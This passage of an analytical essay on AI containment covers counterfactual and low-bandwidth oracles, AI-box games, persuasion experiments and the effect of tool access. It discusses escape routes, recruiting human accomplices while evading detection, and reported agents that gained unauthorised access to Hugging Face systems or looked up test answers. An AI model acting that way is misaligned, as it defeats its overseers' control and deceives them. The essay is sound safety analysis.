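where d is the probability that the answer changes what people do, v is the probability that they catch the error in time, and L is the loss if they don't. To use invented numbers, let L be 1,000 in both cases. If the officers can't check the answer and it has a 50 per cent chance of changing their decision, the expected harm is 0.5 × 1 × 1,000 = 500. If the railway company would certainly act on the proof, but its checker catches 99.9 per cent of bad ones, the expected harm is 1 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. The size of the message doesn't appear in the formula at all.

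Longer messages can still matter indirectly, because they give a system more room to persuade people and are harder for people to check by reading. The railway company can avoid both problems by letting only the checker see the proof. The checker receives a million bits but can't be persuaded, and the engineers learn only one bit, that the proof is valid. However, the checker shows only that the software meets its written specification, so a valid proof won't help if the specification omits trains that reverse.

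Many important answers can't be checked by a program the way a proof can. A government that asks whether a new tax would cause a recession can't test the answer before it acts, and may never find out what would have happened otherwise. For such questions, the operators need some reason to believe that the oracle isn't choosing its answers to influence them.

### Two designs that remove the motive or the means

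*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about an oracle that can affect the world only through its answers. It assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it, and that release would give it the greatest possible reward. An ordinary oracle that maximises reward would then always choose such an answer. The paper proposes two designs meant to prevent this, the counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle.

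The counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. After it answers a question, a random process occasionally triggers an "erasure", which hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the true result and scores the answer. When there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with zero reward and read the answer afterwards. The rule is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

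where o is the oracle's answer and F is the true value of whatever the question was about. I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting the expected value honestly. A common one is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign.

With that score, and an erasure probability of q, the expected reward is

−q × [Var(F | E) + (𝔼(F | E) − o)²].

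The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty that remains about F when an erasure happens. Nobody reads the answer in that case, so the answer can't affect F or this term. The oracle can change only the second term, which it makes zero by answering with the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer can work only on people who read it, and the reward is always zero when someone does. The oracle therefore gains nothing by influencing them, however good at it the oracle is.

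Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6 if nobody had seen a prediction, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, and after people read this the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for matching the profit after publication would do best to predict 10.5, because the company would then make 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for predictions that people read.

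The counterfactual oracle is thus wrong about the world in which people use it, and sometimes that is what they want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that somebody who asks an oracle about future risks hopes people will act on its predictions and so prove them false. A city can ask how many people the next flood will kill if nobody acts on the forecast, and use the answer to plan a barrier. But it can't use the same question to learn how many people the flood will kill once the barrier is built.

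Armstrong and O'Rourke concede several other limits:

- The automatic scoring system must itself be safe from manipulation.
- The question must have a result that the system can measure without anyone reading the answer. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors test the treatment even when an erasure hides the prediction.
- After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle. Otherwise the first one may predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, and the second answer could be influencing the result.

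The oracle also learns only from erased answers. If one answer in 100 is erased and training takes 1,000 scored answers, the operators have to ask about 100,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system plans with, so the operators presumably don't have to throw away real answers.

The low-bandwidth oracle may still have an incentive to influence people, but it can choose only from a list of answers that its operators believe are safe. The operators might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. The oracle must also maximize its reward for only one answer at a time, because an oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

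A limit on message length can also fail when operators use several oracles. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can only check the two halves together, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both could gain from the result.

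This design doesn't stop self-fulfilling answers, because people always read what the oracle chooses. If the oracle predicts which share will perform best next week, investors may buy that share. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether people hear it. They also suggest ways to score answers with no obvious true value. For instance, a funder could pay for both the research project the oracle picks and a random one from the same list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

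The counterfactual design seems stronger in principle, because it removes the motive to manipulate and doesn't require anyone to know which messages are dangerous. A list of short answers gives much less assurance when the question itself is dangerous, as at the early-warning station. But the argument for the counterfactual design applies only to a system that actually maximises the reward its designers wrote down. A system trained with that reward might learn some other goal that produced good predictions during training, and it might still care what people do with the answers they read.

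### Scientist AI and the attempt to do without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing the goals altogether. It argues for a "Scientist AI" that explains the world from observations instead of acting in it to please or imitate people. One component, a world model, would generate theories to account for data, and a second would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty, so the system could report that several theories fit the evidence about equally well. In Bostrom's terms, this is closer to a tool than to an oracle with goals. The paper suggests using it to speed up research and as a guardrail that estimates whether an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm.

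Such a system might need very little bandwidth when used as a guardrail. It could give a one-bit output, blocking an agent's action whenever its estimate of the risk passed a threshold, and would still be useful because agents would do the rest of the work. However, a mistaken approval would let the agent take an action that should have been blocked.

An older objection to oracles is also relevant to this proposal. The essay *Dreams of Friendliness* describes a powerful optimisation process that doesn't share our values as very frightening, even if it only "wants to answer questions". It may have reasons to acquire resources, or to make the questions easier, in order to answer them better. Supporters of Scientist AI can reply that their system wouldn't want anything. The main question is whether a highly capable system can be like that. Good science involves deciding which hypotheses to examine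 and which experiments would distinguish between them, and training a system to do this well might produce one that plans, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

A simpler way to lose the benefit of a non-agentic predictor is to write a short program that repeatedly queries it for which of several actions would most probably achieve some goal, then carries out each answer. The predictor itself still has no goals, but the combination behaves like an agent. The benefit therefore depends on operators keeping the design non-agentic, and they may be under commercial pressure not to.

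### The argument from computability

Some writers hold that no design of this kind could ever be known to be safe. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, base their argument on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alfonseca and colleagues ask for a similar method, Harm(R, D), that would tell whether any program R with input D will harm humans. Their proof that no such method exists takes a few steps:

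1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, without affecting anything outside, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if and only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. If Harm worked for every program, applying it to the new program would reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no method can do this in general, so Harm can't exist.

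To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent system can simulate any program, and that the language it runs in includes an operation that harms humans. Under these assumptions, guaranteeing that the system is harmless would require solving the general problem.

The proof is sound, but it only rules out a method that works for every program. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers only need to know whether particular programs are safe. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. CSER adds that designers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs,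 since the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this. They accept that people handle other undecidable problems with approximate solutions, which at best have a very small but nonzero error rate. They also mention formal verification, which proves that restricted programs meet a specification, but they don't think it can help here because a system able to tackle epidemics or climate change would need a fully general programming language and the state of the world as its input.

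Operators can restrict what surrounds an AI even if they can't prove how the AI itself will behave. Suppose a simple outer program runs the AI for at most an hour. It lights a green lamp if the AI's output is exactly "yes" and a red lamp otherwise, including when time runs out. An engineer can prove that exactly one lamp will light within about an hour without knowing anything about the AI, assuming that the hardware works and the AI can't tamper with the outer program. The halting problem doesn't rule out this proof, because we can always determine whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps by running it for that many steps.

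The operators can't prove in this way that the green lamp will do no harm, because that depends on what people do when they see it, which is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues rule out a checker that approves every harmless program and blocks every harmful one. Their theorem still allows a cautious checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe. Such a checker never approves a harmful program, but it has to block some harmless ones.

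In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, though he grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is verifiable and "in every sense fully controllable". He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that where humanity's existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". That seems too strong, because isolation that removed most of the risk would be very valuable even though the result would not be safe.

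### Restricting an arbitrarily powerful agent

Another argument concerns how powerful the restricted system is. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They set out a representative argument for the hypothesis and ask what a formal model would need to include to test that argument, but they don't say whether the hypothesis is true.

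The argument starts from the premises that any goal people write down will be imperfect, that an agent pursuing it will have reasons to disrupt its environment for resources, and that extreme disruption would kill everyone. People could avoid this by getting the goal exactly right, which the first premise rules out, or by restricting what the agent can do. The last premise is that restrictions will, by default, fail against a sufficiently powerful agent. The agent might act through people and organisations, use tools or copies of itself, interfere with whatever enforces the restriction, or do something nobody foresaw, and only one of these has to work for the argument to hold.

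Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that answers difficult questions and is known to seek power. Its owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. Nobody would expect this to hold a powerful robot for long. A sceptic would reply that a serious isolation system is much better than a chalk circle, but the argument is that it might not look much better to a powerful enough agent.

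The last premise depends heavily on the words "sufficiently powerful". In the earlier notation, it implies that c*(e), the capability threshold for loss of control, is finite for every environment e, so each restriction fails at some level of capability. It doesn't imply that this level is low, or that anyone will ever build a system that reaches it. Kovarik and colleagues assume arbitrarily powerful optimisation and note that it may not be achievable in practice. Their premise could be true even if a yes-or-no light confined every system that people actually build.

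A narrow channel also affects the four routes differently. If the isolation holds, the agent can't send out copies of itself, use outside tools, or reach the mechanism that confines it. It can still act through people, but the agent that Kovarik and colleagues describe manages people in detail to bring about precisely specified outcomes, which takes a lot of information. At 20 bits a day, an oracle can give almost no instructions and can only tip decisions between plans that people have already made. That may be enough to cause serious harm, but it leaves the oracle in a much weaker position to seize and keep power. Unforeseen actions also remain possible, and by their nature nobody can say how likely they are.

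Kovarik and colleagues also say that a model used to examine whether an agent could defeat its restrictions by interfering with them must place those restrictions inside the environment, where the agent might affect them. In a real installation, the shutdown is a physical switch and software enforces the list of permitted answers, but Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle model treats both as fixed rules. Their proofs can therefore show that the incentives work if the isolation holds, but not whether the isolation would hold.

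### What a narrow channel costs

Some tasks require very little output. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from a list of 2²⁰, or just over a million. If chemists have a list of a million compounds, an oracle could identify the most promising one in a single day by answering twenty such questions. The chemists could then test it in the laboratory as they would any other candidate, so they wouldn't have to trust the oracle's answers.

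The oracle couldn't suggest a compound that wasn't on the list, though, or explain its choice. Somebody also has to write the list and think of the questions, which may be most of the work. A program of 8,000 characters needs up to about 52,600 bits, so at 20 bits a day, signalling software of that length could take more than seven years to transmit. The railway company would have to accept a much wider channel and depend on its proof checker for safety.

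Other tasks can't be done well through any channel that waits for a person to act. A system that balances an electricity grid or stops a computer attack has to respond within seconds, and an assistant that books travel is of little use if its owner has to make every booking. The counterfactual oracle rules out still more tasks, because it can answer only questions that somebody can settle by measurement without having seen its answer. It could forecast next month's rainfall, but it couldn't usefully draft a contract or teach a child to read.

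## Could an AI without direct access gain influence anyway?

A public chatbot can communicate far more than a yes-or-no light can, because it can write at length to millions of people. It may have no direct affordances, but its readers have many, such as bank accounts, company logins and keys to laboratories, and anyone who follows its suggestions may use these on its behalf. The main objection to claim (b), that takeover requires direct affordances which people granted in advance, is that a capable system might work through people or gain access that nobody gave it. If it took over entirely through people, claim (c), that takeover requires direct affordances at some point, would also be false.

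### What working through people requires

Suppose a model in a chat window is pursuing some goal of its own, and this requires a change to a company's payment records. One of its users works in the accounts department. For the change to happen through her, three things are necessary:

1. She reads the suggestion.
2. She believes the reason the model gives for it, or at least doesn't question it.
3. She makes the change, at some cost or risk to herself.

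Altering one record would not give an AI power over a society, so these steps would have to succeed repeatedly, with this user or with others. They would also have to go unnoticed by her colleagues, the auditors and the company that runs the model, which may be able to read the conversations.

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so a popular system is sure to have readers. There is now good evidence that chatbots can change what people believe. We can't infer much from either fact about whether chatbots could get people to take actions that require sacrifice, repeatedly and in secret, and there is hardly any direct evidence on that.

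### Paid, deceived and willing helpers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, also argue that an AI could act through human helpers. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book, they write that an AI isn't really trapped on its owner's servers as long as it can interact with users or the wider internet. It could get help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

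The comparison is imperfect because a boss enters prison with money, a reputation and followers who already obey him. The model in the locked room starts with two strangers who may have been told to distrust it. A chatbot with millions of regular users is a better match, because some of them may be attached to it before anyone thinks of restricting it.

Paying people requires money and some way to send it. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that AI agents can already hire people through ordinary freelance websites, but only after a user has supplied card details or a login. An agent with those has direct access, whereas a model in a chat window would have to persuade a user to do the hiring. Krook also describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can advertise jobs for people. He treats the site as a prototype, and some of its users call it a scam.

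Deception reduces the need for persuasion, because the helpers don't have to agree to do anything wrong. Krook points out that people hired for small tasks might not know they were taking part in a crime. Somebody asked to photograph a building or deliver a parcel has no reason to refuse. But deception also takes more planning, because the system has to divide its plan into pieces that all look innocent and adjust it when a helper is late or makes a mistake.

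Yudkowsky and Soares cite ChatGPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, to suggest that an AI could find willing human helpers. When OpenAI withdrew it, partly to replace it with one that flattered users less, many users demanded it back, which surprised some of the company's researchers. The model hadn't been trying to win supporters, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a smart AI could do if it tried.

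The episode is good evidence that people can become attached enough to a model to campaign for it. However, campaigning was legal and took little effort, and the users were asking for something they wanted themselves, as people do when they protest against a company discontinuing a favourite drink. The episode doesn't suggest that they would have broken the law for the model or taken instructions from it about anything else. The supplement also mentions a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, but they came for an evening out and presumably went home when there was no parade.

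A British criminal case involved more serious action. Krook recounts that Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot in December 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen, and the chatbot encouraged him. Police later arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted, so a system without any tools contributed to a serious crime. But Chail was mentally ill and brought the plan to the chatbot himself, and the plan didn't serve any goal of the chatbot's. The case therefore doesn't show that an AI could recruit someone into its own plan, which is probably much harder than encouraging a plan the person already has.

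### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to settle whether a sealed AI could persuade someone to release it by using a role-playing game. People kept telling him that such an AI would be safe because its guard could always refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat, with someone who held this view as the gatekeeper. They would talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper hadn't released him by the end.

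Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out of the box. By his own later account, he played three more games for larger stakes, won one, lost two and then stopped.

After the second game he wrote down a set of rules:

- The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release.
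- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can resist by any means, including simply refusing to be convinced.
- The AI player decides the result of any test within the story. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that it has provided one.
- There is only one gatekeeper, who can't consult anyone else.
- Neither player ever reveals what they said, unless both agree.

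Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that nobody could read the winning argument and claim it wouldn't have worked on them. That is a fair concern about hindsight, but secrecy also prevents anyone from checking why the gatekeepers gave in. They might have heard an argument that would work on most people, or they might have decided that a surprising result would help publicize the dangers of AI, which would not be a reason to release a real AI.

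Even without the secrecy, three wins in five games would be very weak evidence. If the games were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI player's chance of winning would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample wasn't random, because Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing a superhuman AI and couldn't imagine being persuaded to release it. Despite their confidence, such people take arguments about AI unusually seriously, so a security guard with no interest in the subject might have been much harder to persuade.

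Other players were also self-selected. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* gives a gatekeeper's account. People may be more likely to write up a surprising release than a two-hour game in which the gatekeeper kept refusing, so published accounts can't give a reliable success rate.

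The game also differs from the real situation in ways that could make release more or less likely. A gatekeeper who releases the player risks only a few dollars and some embarrassment, and a real operator could end the conversation, sleep on it or ask a colleague. But a real system could offer real money or a real medical discovery, might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky, and could have months. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. They show that someone who had resolved to refuse can give in, at least in a game, but they can't support much more.

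A real laboratory could also require several people to approve any release, a variant that Yudkowsky suggests for future games. If each of three gatekeepers had a 60 per cent chance of giving in, and they decided independently, all three would give in only about 22 per cent of the time. But people who hear the same argument don't decide independently, so the protection would be smaller than this.

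### A large experiment on persuasion

Much better evidence comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and registered their main analyses in advance. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, and rated their agreement again. Their partner was either an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and nobody told them which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

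The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems were still more persuasive than every human group, and moved opinions about 13 points more than the control conversation did.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
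|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved only slightly, and the improvement may have been chance. (The AI's lead over the coached group comes from that experiment alone, and the other leads from a pooled estimate.)

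The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message on average and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The claims didn't have to be true, and participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel lied to.

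The operators of the locked room could use this result. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages restricts an indirect channel, and here it measurably reduced the AI's persuasiveness. But the slowed AI was still about as persuasive as the best-prepared people in the study, so the limit didn't make it harmless. A more capable system might also depend less on how much it writes.

The fourth experiment measured an action: how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

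Neither effect on donations was detectable about four and a half months later, when participants received another £1. The effects on opinions also shrank. Among participants who rated the policies again, typically after ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### From a donation to an accomplice

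Most differences between recruiting an accomplice and raising a donation make recruitment harder. An accomplice risks losing a job or going to prison, perhaps for a reason that the system can't reveal, whereas donating meant giving up part of a £1 bonus for a cause that most people already approve of. The participants had also signed up and been paid for a conversation, and no friend or colleague was there to argue the other side.

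An accomplice also has to stay persuaded for weeks or months, and only about a seventh of one conversation's effect on opinions remained after ten months. A system that talks to someone every day could keep renewing the effect, and might gain more trust than a stranger in an experiment does. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations do this, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future work.

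The experiments may understate the danger in one respect. They measured average effects, but an AI recruiting accomplices can ignore the average person. Suppose one user in 100,000 would do something dangerous if a chatbot asked. A service with 100 million users would have 1,000 such people, while a sample of 6,923 would most likely contain none.

The people with the most useful access may be harder to persuade. A system in a laboratory would need to persuade its engineers, who know what it is and may expect manipulation. Stix and colleagues describe the users whom advanced systems might manipulate as "insufficiently informed", which suggests that training could be a partial defence. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). But these participants knew about topics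 such as housing policy, and nobody was warned that their conversation partner might be trying to use them, so the results don't show how much such a warning would help.

The AI systems in the study were also following instructions to persuade. The results show that they can persuade people, but not whether any system would do so for its own purposes.

### Why plans with many helpers are fragile

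An employee who gets a strange request from a chatbot can refuse, show it to a colleague, or report it, and the company can then search its records for similar conversations. A chatbot's requests are also harder to deny than a human conspirator's private conversations, because they are usually saved in writing.

A small calculation shows how quickly this risk grows. Let h be the chance that a person the system approaches becomes a helper, and q the chance that the person makes a report that leads somebody to stop the plan. To get k helpers, the system has to approach about k/h people. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them stops it is

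(1 − q)^(k/h) ≈ e^(−kq/h).

Suppose that each person the system approaches has a 10 per cent chance of helping (h) and a 2 per cent chance of making a damaging report (q). To get one helper, the system must approach about ten people, and it has an 82 per cent chance of avoiding a damaging report. To get ten helpers, it must approach about 100 people, and the chance falls to 13 per cent. To get fifty, it must approach about 500 people, and the chance is about 1 in 24,000.

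The outcome depends on q/h, the number of damaging reports per helper, and a more capable system could improve both q and h. If better persuasion raised h to 20 per cent and a better choice of people lowered q to 1 per cent, the chance of recruiting ten helpers without a damaging report would rise from 13 to about 61 per cent. Deceiving helpers might lower q further, since they would see nothing to report. Companies also receive many complaints about odd chatbot behaviour and may overlook the important one. The calculation supports the sceptic for systems near today's level of persuasion, but it can't rule out success by a much better persuader.

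Helpers are also slow. They sleep, misunderstand instructions and change their minds. A system that can't operate anything itself has to wait for them, which gives others more time to notice. A plan that needs two people for an afternoon is much less likely to be discovered than one that needs a thousand for a year, and holding power over a country against resistance seems closer to the second. A system would therefore have good reason to use its first helpers to get direct access, then rely on people less. If most feasible paths involve this step, the possibility of working through people refutes (b) but leaves (c) close to true in practice.

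### Handing over decisions without persuasion

An AI system needn't persuade anyone if people hand over decisions to it for their own reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such handovers could permanently disempower humanity even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system makes a coordinated bid for power.

The argument begins with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people control them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems need people to function. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she can pay for it because somebody else wants her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour.

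If AI systems did most of this work more cheaply, most people would by default stop earning wages, and their spending would have less influence on what companies produce. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Companies that kept close human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend some of the money on lobbying, which would make the change harder to reverse. In the milder outcome, people would stay comfortable but have very little influence over how society is run. In the worse one, AI systems would outbid them for land, energy and other necessities, and they could no longer afford them.

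In principle, an AI could gain influence without direct access, because people can simply approve whatever it recommends. But waiting for approval causes delays that competition would push companies to reduce, so they would probably connect the models directly. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect people to grant access than to think that AI systems could do without it.

This is passive loss of control, not takeover, so it can't refute (b) or (c), but it could make a later takeover easier. An official who has stopped checking a model's advice already reads it, believes it and acts on it, so a system that did seek power would have much less persuading to do.

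Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives, and their figures describe today's economy, in which people still do most of the work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegating decisions isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people can challenge the decisions, replace the systems and take back authority. The main question is whether people would keep those abilities in practice. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode them, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

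### When capability brings access with it

A system might also obtain direct access that nobody meant to give it, by persuading someone or by finding a weakness in the software around it. A burglar has to get into a house to rob it, but locking the door matters much less if the burglar can pick locks. Similarly, access can be necessary for takeover even if people cannot withhold it from a system that can obtain it in these ways.

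Let g be the probability that people grant a system enough access for a takeover attempt, and let a be the probability that it obtains that access itself if they don't. Then

P(enough access) = g + (1 − g) × a.

People decide g, while a depends on how capable the system is, how likely it is to try, and how well it is isolated. In an invented example, stricter rules reduce g from 30 to 10 per cent. For a weak system with a = 2 per cent, the probability of enough access falls from about 31 to 12 per cent. For a strong one with a = 90 per cent, it falls only from 93 to 91 per cent, because the strong system would probably gain enough access even if people didn't grant it.

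This argument is circular if "capable" means able to get access from any starting point. Capable systems would then get access by definition, and we would learn nothing about the systems that companies build. Avoiding this requires defining capability in other terms, such as skill at programming or persuasion, and then asking how likely a system with that skill is to gain access from a particular set-up.

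The set-up matters because a system can obtain new access only by using a channel it already has. A system in the locked room has to start with the two researchers or a flaw in the isolation. An agent that already runs code on a networked computer has many more places to start, so its a is higher at the same level of skill. Each unauthorised step might also be detected, so isolation may give operators a warning even if the system could eventually defeat it.

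Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

One such case shows that *a* isn't zero for current agents. It is also evidence against assuming that a system has only the access its operators meant to give it. Estimating the size of *a* would require knowing how many comparable tests ended without anything similar. It is also hard to separate the agents' skill from their operator's mistakes, since Axios reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. The agents already had software tools, so the case is weak evidence about a model that can only write text.

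The incident also provides little evidence about the desire for power that takeover arguments assume. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to solve the test problem it had set them (Fortune, 2026). This is somewhat reassuring about their goals but not about access, which they gained while doing an ordinary task. If agents can exceed their permissions just to do well on a test, a future system could gain access its operators hadn't granted even without unusual ambitions.

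## How much more can a model do with tools and network access?

Keeping a system away from tools and the internet is worthwhile only if the system can do much less without them. Researchers can measure the difference by giving one model the same tasks with and without tools. Most published comparisons instead test a new model against an old one. The new model often has better tools too, so the results don't separate the effect of capability from the effect of access.

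### The same model with and without tools

Some of the cleanest comparisons are in system cards, in which developers report their own tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives scores with and without tools on several tests, for that model and for earlier ones such as Claude Opus 5. All scores below are out of 100.

| Test | What the model has to do | Fable 5.1, without → with tools | Opus 5, without → with tools |
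|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard questions from dozens of subjects | 60.9 → 65.0 | 56.6 → 63.6 |
| Chartography | Read specialised charts | 42.6 → 86.2 | 29.6 → 83.0 |
| BenchCAD | Write code that reproduces an industrial part from pictures of it | 43.7 → 84.3 | 36.6 → 82.1 |
| GDP.pdf | Answer professional questions from long documents | 85.4 → 85.1 | 83.4 → 85.5 |

Tools roughly doubled Fable 5.1's score on two of these tests and made no real difference on GDP.pdf, where the model already had the documents it needed. Tools including web search and code execution added only 4 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam's questions were chosen so that a quick web search wouldn't answer them, which presumably limits the gain.

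The largest gains came on tests for which Anthropic lists no web tools. For Chartography and BenchCAD, the model had an image-cropping tool and a container, which is an isolated workspace with the image files and some standard software. It could enlarge the part of a chart it needed to read, or check a component it had designed against the pictures. The operators of the locked room could supply all of this without a network connection. Cutting off the internet would therefore leave these gains in place, and removing them would require taking away code execution too.

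How much tools improve a score depends on which model uses them, so it is hard to separate the tools' contribution from the model's. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 with tools scored 8.4 points more than Opus 5 without them. This gain can be divided in two ways, both correct. Giving Opus 5 tools adds 7.0 points, and then switching to Fable 5.1 adds 1.4. If the switch comes first, it adds 4.3 points, and the tools then add 4.1.

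In these results, tools usually helped the weaker model more. On Chartography, Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by 13 points without tools and by only about 3 with them. This may be partly because a model with a high score has less room to improve. On a set of 49 research-level maths problems, Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with fewer safeguards) scored 91.3 per cent without tools and 93.9 per cent with them, a gain of little more than one problem. On a harder test, the stronger model might benefit more.

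Web access can also let a model cheat on a test by finding the answers online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam, had another model review the transcripts, and marked answers wrong if the model had looked them up. It also restricted the tool for opening web pages, after internal tests showed that a model could use a less restricted version to get more network access than intended.

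### How much training is a tool worth?

A gain of 40 points at reading charts and a gain of 4 points on an exam are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing power C reaches a certain score once it has a tool. If a model without the tool would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, then

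compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Davidson and colleagues' clearest example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters whose developers trained it to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3's training had used 20 times as much compute, so they judged that tools had improved Toolformer's performance on these tests by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Their equivalent figure for WebGPT, which learned to answer questions with a web browser, was more than 13-fold. The extra training used about 0.1 per cent as much compute as the original training for Toolformer and about 0.01 per cent for WebGPT.

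Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' results rather than running their own experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. The extra training also changed the models, so these comparisons don't hold the model completely fixed. The models were also weak by today's standards. A model that is bad at arithmetic gains a lot from a calculator, so we shouldn't expect the same factor of 20 from a model that can already do the sums. The newer results from Anthropic are better controlled, but they are reported in points on each test rather than in units of compute.

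The unit also can't measure the benefit of some tools. More training can substitute for a search engine on facts that were available at training time. But no amount of training can give a model today's date or let it send an email, so C′ doesn't exist for these tasks. Access and training are partial substitutes when a model answers questions, but much less so when it has to act.

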